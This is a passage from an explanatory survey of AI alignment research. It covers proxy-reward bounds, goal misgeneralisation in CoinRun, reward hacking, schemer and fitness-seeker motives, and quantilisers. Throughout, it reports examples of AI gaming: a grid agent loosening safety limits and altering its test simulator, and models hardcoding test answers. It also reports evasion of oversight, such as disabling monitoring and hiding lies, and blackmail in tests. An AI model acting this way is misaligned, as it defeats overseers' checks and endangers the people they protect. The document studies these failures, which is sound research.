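The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few power cuts and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. Once someone notices this trick, the designer can change the reward to rule it out. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real difficulty is that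 there are too many other tricks for anyone to list in advance.

### A minimum number of bits

Theorem 1 turns this into a lower bound. Let t be the safety threshold. Let q be the baseline term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under the best uninformed target. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To find the attainability of an outcome, take the highest probability with which a well-informed system could bring it about, and average that over the ways the world might be. If the system performs at or above the threshold, then

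I(r; r′) ≥ D(t ‖ q) / p,

where

D(t ‖ q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that comes up heads with probability t to one that comes up heads with probability q. So a safe proxy needs at least as many bits as this divergence divided by the attainability.

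Thinking of the proxy as a ranked list of outcomes helps explain the division by attainability. The system goes down the list until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the system will go through about a million entries on average. The designer doesn't know in advance where it will stop, so the first million or so entries all need to be fairly good. D is the least information per entry that could raise their quality from the baseline to the threshold.

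Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The divergence is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

Multiplying by a million gives 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs. A designer could specify that much. The next table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and makes the other inputs more extreme.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Least information required |
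|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a quintillion | 290,000 terabytes |

Making the baseline ten thousand times smaller less than quadruples the requirement, because the baseline appears inside a logarithm. Attainability matters far more. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so a designer who conveyed everything that way would need at least 2.3 million comparisons for the first row, a big but feasible project. An attainability of one in a trillion would take at least 2.3 trillion, or nearly 300 from every person alive.

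However, the designer doesn't have to supply the information by hand. Anything the proxy contains about people's wishes counts toward the theorem's bound, including what it learned from their writing. A target built on a language model, as Barnett proposed, might meet a bound of several gigabytes. Meeting the bound wouldn't make the target safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum and the true requirement could be much higher.

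Marklund and colleagues think the amount of information a designer would have to specify is impractical. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem is about the information needed to find some acceptable outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its description is. For D to reach a terabyte in the example above, the baseline term would need nearly five trillion zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit.

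A defender of the theorem could reply that such numbers are realistic, because most possible streams of data are noise and only a tiny fraction would record a working energy grid. That may be so, but it makes another of the theorem's assumptions much harder to accept.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so a system that learns people like one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. Even two records of the grid's operation that differed by a single character would have unrelated values. Nobody's preferences are like that, and the paper acknowledges this limitation.

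Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps very little. They consider a world where each policy leads to one definite outcome, and assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members.

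Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Similar outcomes probably do tend to be attainable together, so the true figure is likely to lie between these two. But they are so far apart that, without a good estimate of attainability, the theorem can't show that a designer would have to specify a prohibitive amount of information.

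Because p refers to the most attainable group, a single reliable option is enough to make the bound weak. For example, if the system could always switch itself off and leave the world alone, and people valued all the resulting outcomes about equally, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be about 2.3 bits. This fits the common-sense view that doing nothing takes less specifying than curing a disease, though a system that only did nothing would be useless.

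Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that information about which results are attainable reveals nothing about which ones people want. This is questionable too, since people have spent thousands of years arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, and a system could learn something about their wishes by observing those surroundings.

The system also cannot use what it learns about the world to improve its proxy, because the designer fixes the proxy beforehand. Marklund and colleagues regard this approach as clearly worse than updating the proxy along the way. To update it, the designer could give feedback after watching the system act, or the system could ask about outcomes it was unsure of or learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such updating would prevent catastrophe.

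In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider these methods promising but warn against expecting too much from them. A system that keeps learning from human feedback may in effect be maximising human approval over the long term. If so, it still has a fixed target, and Turner's objection to maximising approval would apply.

The wider argument depends most on the assumption that the gap exists. The theorem takes the primordial value as an input and doesn't prove that it is low. If maximising an arbitrary target usually went tolerably well, the baseline term might be 0.4 instead of 0.01. With the same threshold of 0.5 and attainability of one in a million, the requirement would fall to about 4 kilobytes. The robot example makes a low primordial value plausible, but only informally. Someone who makes the symmetry rebuttal, for instance, could reject the gap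 without disputing the mathematics.

So the theorem supports the claim that if arbitrary targets are disastrous and no outcome is reliably attainable, a carefully chosen target will also be disastrous unless it contains a great deal of information. It doesn't establish premise 3 of the numbered argument, that most quantities are disastrous when a system maximises them hard. The conditional claim is still useful, because a designer would never choose a target at random and might hope that a reasonable effort to choose a good one would be enough.

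### Limited optimisation

Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' law) concerns systems that optimise less. Such a system starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts towards those with higher expected proxy reward, but is penalised for moving away from its original mixture. It multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ sets the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

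For example, if two starting policies have proxy scores of 1 and 0, the system chooses the first with a probability of 52.5% when λ is 0.1 and over 99.99% when λ is 10.

According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the system does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some starting policies have a chance of being truly better than others. A little optimisation of a very crude target can therefore help, even when unlimited optimisation of the same target would be catastrophic.

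The guarantee applies to some proxy, not necessarily the one the designer has. The proof uses a faint copy of the true reward with added random noise that is unrelated to what people want. The guarantee doesn't cover a proxy with a consistent bias, such as one that always overrates pleasant lies. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the benefit would be or give a way to find a suitable λ.

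Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways. During reinforcement learning, they often penalise a language model for moving far from its original version, or stop training early. Quantilisers, a proposed alternative to maximisers, use a related idea. Marklund and colleagues note that any such limit also restricts how useful the system can be.

The paper also says that its results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but this doesn't settle how the trained systems behave. Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop early, and deploy it with frozen parameters, meaning that its internal numbers no longer change. The paper points out that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective while it is in use. It might still behave as though it were, and the paper leaves the question of when frozen systems are safe to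 future research.

### Why the extreme case is hard to test

These models represent catastrophe as a low score. Kovarik and colleagues consider a more specific claim, the weak version of what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which is that almost any goal specification would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. The claim is weak because it leaves open how much optimisation this would take and whether anyone could build such a system, so a person could accept it and still think that AI poses little danger. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether it is true, but ask what sort of model could help to settle the question.

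They start from a typical argument for the claim, which combines imperfect specification and instrumental convergence with the further step that a powerful enough system would get round any restrictions. To illustrate this step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act on its behalf, build a second robot without those orders, damage its own cameras so it can't see the chalk, or rub the chalk out.

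A model that could test this argument would have to allow each of its steps to happen:

- Human concepts such as happiness and harm can't be basic parts of the model. A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" leaves out the whole difficulty of specifying values.
- The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A boat crash in a racing game doesn't count.
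- The system must have at least one way round its restrictions. The model might contain other agents that respond flexibly, allow the system to copy itself, make the restrictions part of the world it can change, or include facts that the designer didn't know.

The model should also be a genuine attempt to describe reality. To prove anything with it, experts would need to find strategies and show rigorously that they are nearly optimal. Nobody can do this for the real world, which has all the other features, and the toy problems where it is possible usually lack them. Each requirement makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that met them all might be far too complicated for a proof.

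By this standard, the models of incomplete proxies and uninformed targets can't show whether extreme optimisation would cause extinction. They represent the things people value as given quantities, such as the amount of b or the score of an outcome. They can show how a wrong target lowers those quantities, but they don't include any people whom a system might have a reason to remove.

Experiments are also difficult, because a direct test of the claim could kill everyone and most indirect tests would require somebody to build powerful AI first. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger of extinction from AI is real. If they are right, the lack of a proof or a demonstration is poor evidence that the danger is small. They are more hopeful about dividing the question into parts that researchers could study separately with simpler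 models.

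## Training a system towards a chosen quantity and checking the result

Even if researchers found an acceptable quantity and wrote a reward function that measured it without error, they would still have to train a system to pursue it and then check whether the training had worked. Both steps are hard because very different goals can produce identical behaviour in every situation anyone has tried.

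### Why a perfect score leaves the goal open

If two quantities give the same score in every training episode, training adjusts the system in the same way whichever one the designer intended. Which goal the system learns then depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations.

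Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so a player can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. At least three goals fit that training equally well.

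| Possible goal | Coin beside the end wall (training) | Coin elsewhere, and an end wall the character can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the right-hand end | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs through the wall |

After training, the system reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places, with the wall still solid. The system dodged enemies and jumped obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

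Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which a system in unfamiliar surroundings does nothing sensible. They think a wrong goal could be more dangerous, because the system can use all its skills to pursue it. This failure also differs from reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The CoinRun system scored badly on a correct reward function.

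Langosco and colleagues reduced the error by training more systems with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the results, and doing it in more levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that systems trained with coins spread across only the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere.

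Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a mouse in a maze game, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese was placed somewhere else, the mouse still went to that corner. They then widened the area in which the cheese could appear during training, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Nobody has a general rule for how much variety in training is enough.

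In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the system chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in the training indicated whether the designers cared about colour or shape.

A game with keys and chests shows how a system can come to pursue a means as if it were an end. The system earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so grabbing every key in sight helped it earn more points. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the system still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. Like keys, money and influence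 are useful for many tasks, so training on many tasks could easily reward a system for pursuing them.

Later work on CoinRun shows how easily a score can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained a standard system and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The difference could easily come from better survival skills rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level, the trained system jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

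Armstrong and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed no reward information from the new levels. Their system collected images from 50 of these levels and produced two hypotheses, that the reward had been for getting the coin or that it had been for reaching the right-hand end. The system could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis, and the person would choose the correct one. With that one answer and some further practice, the system got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that received no answer and pursued the average of the two hypotheses got it in 65.42%.

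This is real progress on a small problem, but outsiders can't easily check the method because it belongs to Aligned AI, the company where two of the researchers worked. The improved system also practised on the new kind of level, unlike the standard one, and it still missed the coin more than a quarter of the time.

All these remedies require access to situations in which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. It is easy to create one by putting a coin in the middle of a level. For a very capable AI, the most important such situation may be a real opportunity to take power from people, which nobody can safely include in its training.

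### What reward does to a system

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that training a system with rewards will not usually produce a reward optimiser, by which he means a system that would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Many researchers had assumed that a system trained this way would end up wanting reward itself.

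People could train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button to reward it each time it succeeds. Each press would strengthen the computations that led to success, such as those for recognising rubbish and finding the bin. It would strengthen thoughts about the button only if the robot was already having them. The robot might later become clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner argues that by then it would care about putting rubbish in the bin. It would leave the button alone because it would foresee that pressing it would make it care about button-pressing instead, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin.

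Training favours anything that reliably goes along with reward as strongly as it favours reward itself. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a bin, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the bin, and if the bin is the only red object in the room, it also selects for reaching red objects. This is a problem for the common argument that training will produce a system that wants reward because such a system will get the most reward.

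Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, since training won't produce a system that maximises it, and should instead study how particular rewards produce particular motives. If he is right, much of the work on the choice problem was misplaced, but the prediction problem is just as urgent. A system that doesn't seek reward could still be unsafe. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, observes that the robot might seize the button to stop people from changing its values.

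Turner restricts his argument to training methods that adjust a system's tendencies directly, without having it plan against a model of the world. The argument applies less well to game-playing programs that search ahead for high-scoring moves, and some researchers expect the most capable future systems to plan in a similar way. Turner also said that he had not analysed systems that begin as language models. Their training text includes discussion of reward, so thoughts about reward may already be present for reinforcement learning to strengthen when it begins.

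In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes expects future AI to plan and to learn mainly from reward, as he thinks the human brain does. Part of such a system learns to estimate how much reward a plan will bring, and the system uses these estimates to choose plans. The estimates can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. If the system keeps learning after deployment, each action leads to a correction, so Byrnes thinks that misgeneralisation matters mainly for irreversible actions, such as permanently rewriting the reward function, and for actions the system never takes because it already estimates that they will bring little reward.

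Byrnes gives a human example in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though their brains would register the drug as extremely rewarding. An alcoholic may go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. These choices make sense to the people making them, but someone who had designed the brain's reward system would see the first as overruling the reward and the second as tampering with it.

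Training for longer would bring a system's motives closer to its reward function, but if the function has errors, a system that fits it too well will exploit them. Byrnes imagines one that gets good ratings by kidnapping the raters' families. Stopping the training early leaves the motives rough and dependent on the order in which the system learned things. Byrnes has no general solution to this dilemma.

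He also doubts that anyone knows how to write a suitable reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because only detected lies can be penalised. Byrnes therefore expects a capable system to learn not to get caught, even though penalising lies seems like a good idea. He thinks the same problem affects almost every reward function that depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world.

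He proposes instead a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking. People can feel proud when they imagine a friend's approval, or distressed about somebody far away, so he thinks human brains contain a reward of this kind. Nobody has yet written a version for a machine. Human kindness makes it plausible that a suitable reward function exists, though people vary greatly in how kind they are.

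In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put several of these possibilities into one framework, the behavioural selection model. They start from the fact that training keeps some patterns of computation and discards others, and ask which patterns would cause themselves to be kept. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives several prominent answers. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to keep its influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain the power to pursue it later. A kludge is a collection of smaller motives that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering users or writing code that passes the tests.

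The table applies these answers to a coding model that earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests.

| What drives the model | In training | If it could disable its monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passes the tests, cheating where that works | Would do so if that secured more reward |
| A long-term goal that needs power | The same | Would do so if that brought lasting power |
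| A collection of motives that paid off | The same | Probably wouldn't carry out a plan so unlike its training |

The middle column is identical because, in the idealised model, there is one best way to behave in training and every surviving pattern has found it. Real training is messier, and different motives may leave different traces. The follow-up also concedes that the model omits important influences, above all what an AI might come to want by reflecting on its own motives. The framework is better for listing possibilities than for estimating how likely each one is. (Whether current models have goals coherent enough to fit any of these descriptions is a separate dispute.)

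### Reward hacking in language models

Language models complicate these accounts because they already have many humanlike patterns of behaviour when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then makes some of these patterns more common and others rarer. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that the effect of this training on a model's motives depends on what it rewards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 patterns in a new model are kind and stay kind, six are kind until betrayal would be advantageous, and 34 are rude or incoherent. Rewarding kindness can remove the 34. But the six look just like the 60 during training, so the model ends up about 91% reliably kind and 9% treacherous, the same ten-to-one ratio as before. Byrnes thinks the ratio started out favourable because kind behaviour in human writing seldom conceals a plot.

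Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, could make the ratio worse. It rewards success however the model achieves it, and some early versions used faulty tests that models could pass by cheating. Byrnes cites users' reports that models trained this way lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Developers can repair faulty tests, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the remaining harm.

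In a typical reward hack, a model writes a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of one that solves the problem. This doesn't prove that the model wants reward, though it is sometimes taken to, because a model would do the same if it wanted to pass the tests or look successful, or if it had picked up the habit. Tampering with the scoring when this did nothing for the task would be stronger evidence that a model wants reward itself.

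In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude, the company's language model, would rewrite its own reward function after they gradually led it in that direction. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive to seize the reward signal, at least in that model. It is weaker evidence about subtler kinds of reward-seeking that need no tampering, such as choosing answers because a grader will like them.

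A model that cheats out of habit may stop when developers fix the tests. But if a model cheats because it wants reward, a more capable version would have a reason to find new ways to get it, including deceiving the people who award it.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with evolution for much of their case that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. They set it out in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares returned to the junk-food example and emphasised that technology turned a small gap between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to fail in a similar way when AI gains more power.

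The book goes further and calls the preferences of a mature AI practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The analogy supports the claim about prediction better than the claim about alignment, which also needs an argument about which goals fit the training, such as a counting argument.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the analogy. They founded the AI company Mechanize, which critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute, but their objection is serious. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, so it can shape the learning process but not the resulting brain. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, directly adjusts every parameter in the network. Barnett and colleagues therefore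 think that evolution is more like training a program that then trains another program, and that unpredictable results would be no surprise.

They prefer to compare AI training with human learning. We can confidently predict that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will come to think so too. In this sense, people often do get what they train for.

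Byrnes accepts part of this. Evolution produced human drives, and those drives then shaped what each person wanted, so two steps separated selection from behaviour. He expects AI developers to write the reward function themselves, which leaves only one step, but he thinks that step is enough to cause serious trouble.

The CoinRun results support him on that point. The systems learned the wrong goal even though the reward function was correct and gradient descent could adjust every parameter of their networks. That control doesn't help when the training data don't distinguish between goals. Human learning has the same weakness. The child's upbringing makes it easy to predict an opinion about ordinary loans, but harder to predict one about a contract that avoids charging interest by having the borrower sell a house and buy it back at a higher price.

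CoinRun gives little support to the claim that trained goals are practically impossible to predict. "Go right" was an obvious alternative to "get the coin", and a small change to the training greatly reduced the error. The main disagreement is about whether the goals of a far more capable system would be as easy to guess and correct.

Another objection is that AI developers don't leave selection to nature. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training for a particular task to breeding animals. Breeders choose the traits they want and can change course when a litter turns out badly. Some who favour this comparison think careful breeding for friendliness could keep working far beyond human levels of ability. The comparison describes developers' work better than natural selection does, but breeders also select on what they can see. An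 animal clever enough to understand the breeding programme could act friendly to stay in it.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution has no goals for its products to go against, and that researchers now have something better than an analogy because they can observe how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations. The first point is mostly about wording, since one can restate the comparison in terms of what selection favoured. The second is stronger, since Langosco and colleagues, for example, were able to test by experiment whether a correct reward was enough.

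People still disagree about what the direct evidence shows. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of language models blackmailing people in test scenarios, cheating on coding tasks, and flattering users, which they take as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are thoroughly human and that most of them are rare. That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but people discussing the essay pointed out that a human with superhuman power could also be a disaster, so motives needn't be alien to be dangerous.

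### Inferring a goal from behaviour

To learn from such cases, or from any test, people have to infer the goal behind the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the goal, even when the observer knows exactly what someone would do in every situation. They discuss how an AI could learn human preferences, but the mathematics applies equally to people trying to learn an AI's.

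They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation:

π = p(R).

An observer can see the agent's policy π but not its planner p or its reward function R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the same policy. Everything the agent does is therefore consistent with every possible reward function.

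Suppose a woman orders tea every day in a café that also serves coffee. Her behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

- She likes tea and chooses whatever she likes most.
- She hates tea and always chooses whatever she likes least.
- She has no preferences and orders tea automatically.

A friend would bring her tea if he accepted the first description and coffee if he accepted the second. Watching more of her orders can't show which description is right, because both already predict every order she will ever place. Armstrong and Mindermann combine their result with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some possible set of wants for which its performance would fall short of the best achievable by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

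Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward function that generates the policy must contain at least roughly as much information as the policy, and the absurd explanations contain hardly any more. Both "wants exactly what she does, and does it" and "wants nothing" can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. A realistic account of a person's values and biases is likely to be longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds very little, so "likes tea and chooses well" is about as simple as "hates tea and chooses badly".

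This part of the argument is less rigorous than the basic theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the result should hold in reasonable languages, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't come from observation alone, such as which choices count as mistakes. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

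The theorem is less damaging to AI testing than it first appears. If testers knew what a system would do in every situation, they would not need to know its goal. They want to know the goal because they have seen the system in only some situations and have to predict its behaviour in the rest. If they can assume that the system is reasonably competent, further tests can rule out many goals. For example, when the CoinRun system ran past the coin, it was more reasonable to infer that it was not pursuing the coin than that it was pursuing the coin very incompetently.

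Langosco and colleagues quantified this kind of inference in a small grid world. They calculated the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a simple device reacting to whatever was in front of it. The probability of an agent was over 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and about 7% for paths that wandered at random. The method worked because the researchers could list every possible goal, one for each accessible square. They note that in a large, complicated environment, a suitable set of goals is generally hard to find and the computation soon becomes unmanageable.

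Barnett and colleagues think that the reasoning behind worries about hidden motives would also justify suspecting ordinary people. A coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They say the same about an AI that seems friendly. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats the possibility of a hidden motive as evidence for one. However, people trust their coworkers partly because they know a lot about human motives, and it is uncertain how much of this knowledge applies to AI. If Byrnes is right, it applies fairly well to a model that mostly imitates human writing, and less well to one trained heavily to succeed at tasks.

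Testers also can't give a system a real chance to take over to see what it does, for the same reason developers can't train on one. They can stage a fake opportunity, but a capable system might recognise it as a test.

A model's written reasoning offers some further evidence. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may value reward for its own sake. It may also want reward as a means to something else, be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or be repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. The LessWrong post *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes using a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal activity together to try to reconstruct the principles it actually follows.

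A system's internals are also hard to interpret. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares a model's billions of parameters to a person's DNA, and reports the book's view that engineers understand how parameters determine behaviour even less than biologists understand how DNA does. The CoinRun networks were far smaller, and one part of them, the critic, looked like an obvious place to find the goal. The critic estimated future reward, while another part, the actor, chose the moves.

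Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They were highest when the character was touching the end wall, so a tester who inferred the system's goal from them would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. The character reached it 114 times and ran straight through each time.

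## Building a system that does not maximise

A designer who doesn't know what an AI could safely maximise can build one that doesn't maximise. The system could pick a good option without searching for the best, follow rules about its own actions, or act on many limited motives instead of one target. All of these designs give up some usefulness, and critics doubt that such a system could do the hardest work people want from AI.

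### Quantilisers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which is a set of possible actions and the probability of each under ordinary behaviour. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, favouring actions that were more likely to begin with. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human would be to perform them.

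Suppose an AI has to make money on the stock market, and the base distribution contains a million equally likely trading plans that a human might adopt. One of them would crash the market, but a crash does not lower a plan's score. With q at 1%, the quantiliser picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the highest scores. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is among them, and the quantiliser has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. A maximiser would always choose that plan if it had the highest score.

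More generally, let D(a) be the probability of action a under ordinary behaviour and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

The same limit applies to any group of actions taken together. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q set to 1% has a chance of at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are dangerous or what is wrong with the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

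The formula also limits the chance of good outcomes. If one ordinary research plan in 100 million would cure a certain disease, a quantiliser with q at 1% has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing such a plan. To make success likely, the designer would have to reduce q to about one in 100 million. The limit on the chance of disaster would then be 0.000001 / 0.00000001, or 100, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilisers are therefore better suited to doing ordinary work unusually well than to doing things ordinary people almost never achieve.

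A designer may not notice when q has become too small. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning. The designer also has to find a trustworthy base distribution. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but they contain human mistakes, and none exist for work that nobody has done.

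Risk also builds up over repeated decisions. A quantiliser that made 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. If ordinary behaviour had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each time, the figure would be about 1%. A series of steps that are each fairly normal can also add up to a plan that no human would have followed. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. MIRI presented the design as a subject for further research.

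A quantiliser also might not remain one. A system that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI notes that a quantiliser would avoid this if handing its decisions to a maximiser were very unlikely under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both can be true, and which matters more depends on the job, since building a powerful optimiser is fairly normal for an AI engineer but would be strange for an accountant.

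Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He treats an action's true value as its proxy score plus a hidden part that the designer failed to write down. If the hidden part can only subtract value, and subtracts k points on average under ordinary behaviour, it subtracts at most k/q on average under a quantiliser. With k at one point, reducing q from 50% to 1% raises the greatest possible average loss from 2 points to 100. The guarantee improves only if the proxy score rises by more than 98 points.

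The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also add unlimited value. Ordinary behaviour might then look harmless on average because some actions do enough good to offset the damage done by others, and the quantiliser might select only the damaging ones. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilisers on human demonstrations of three simple tasks, each with a misleading proxy. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded being as far to the right as possible. A system that maximised the proxy sat on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

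The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at a q of 1%, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The experiments therefore suggest that limited optimisation of a bad proxy is safer than unlimited optimisation, but they give less reason to prefer it to copying people.

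### Scoring actions and combining motives

Another option is an objective that scores actions, like the one that gave the library system a point for each reminder. Such an objective can't direct work when nobody knows the steps, such as finding a cure for a disease. Action scores are more promising as limits on a system that gets its direction from elsewhere. People have many limits like this, from a fear of heights to a refusal to kill.

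A rule against lying can apply to each statement as the system makes it ("Do not lie") or to an outcome ("Make the number of lies in the world as small as possible"). A system that maximised its success at the second rule might lie today to prevent two lies tomorrow, or stop everyone from speaking. A designer who wants the first rule has to avoid training the second, even though both would lead to the same behaviour in most ordinary conversations.

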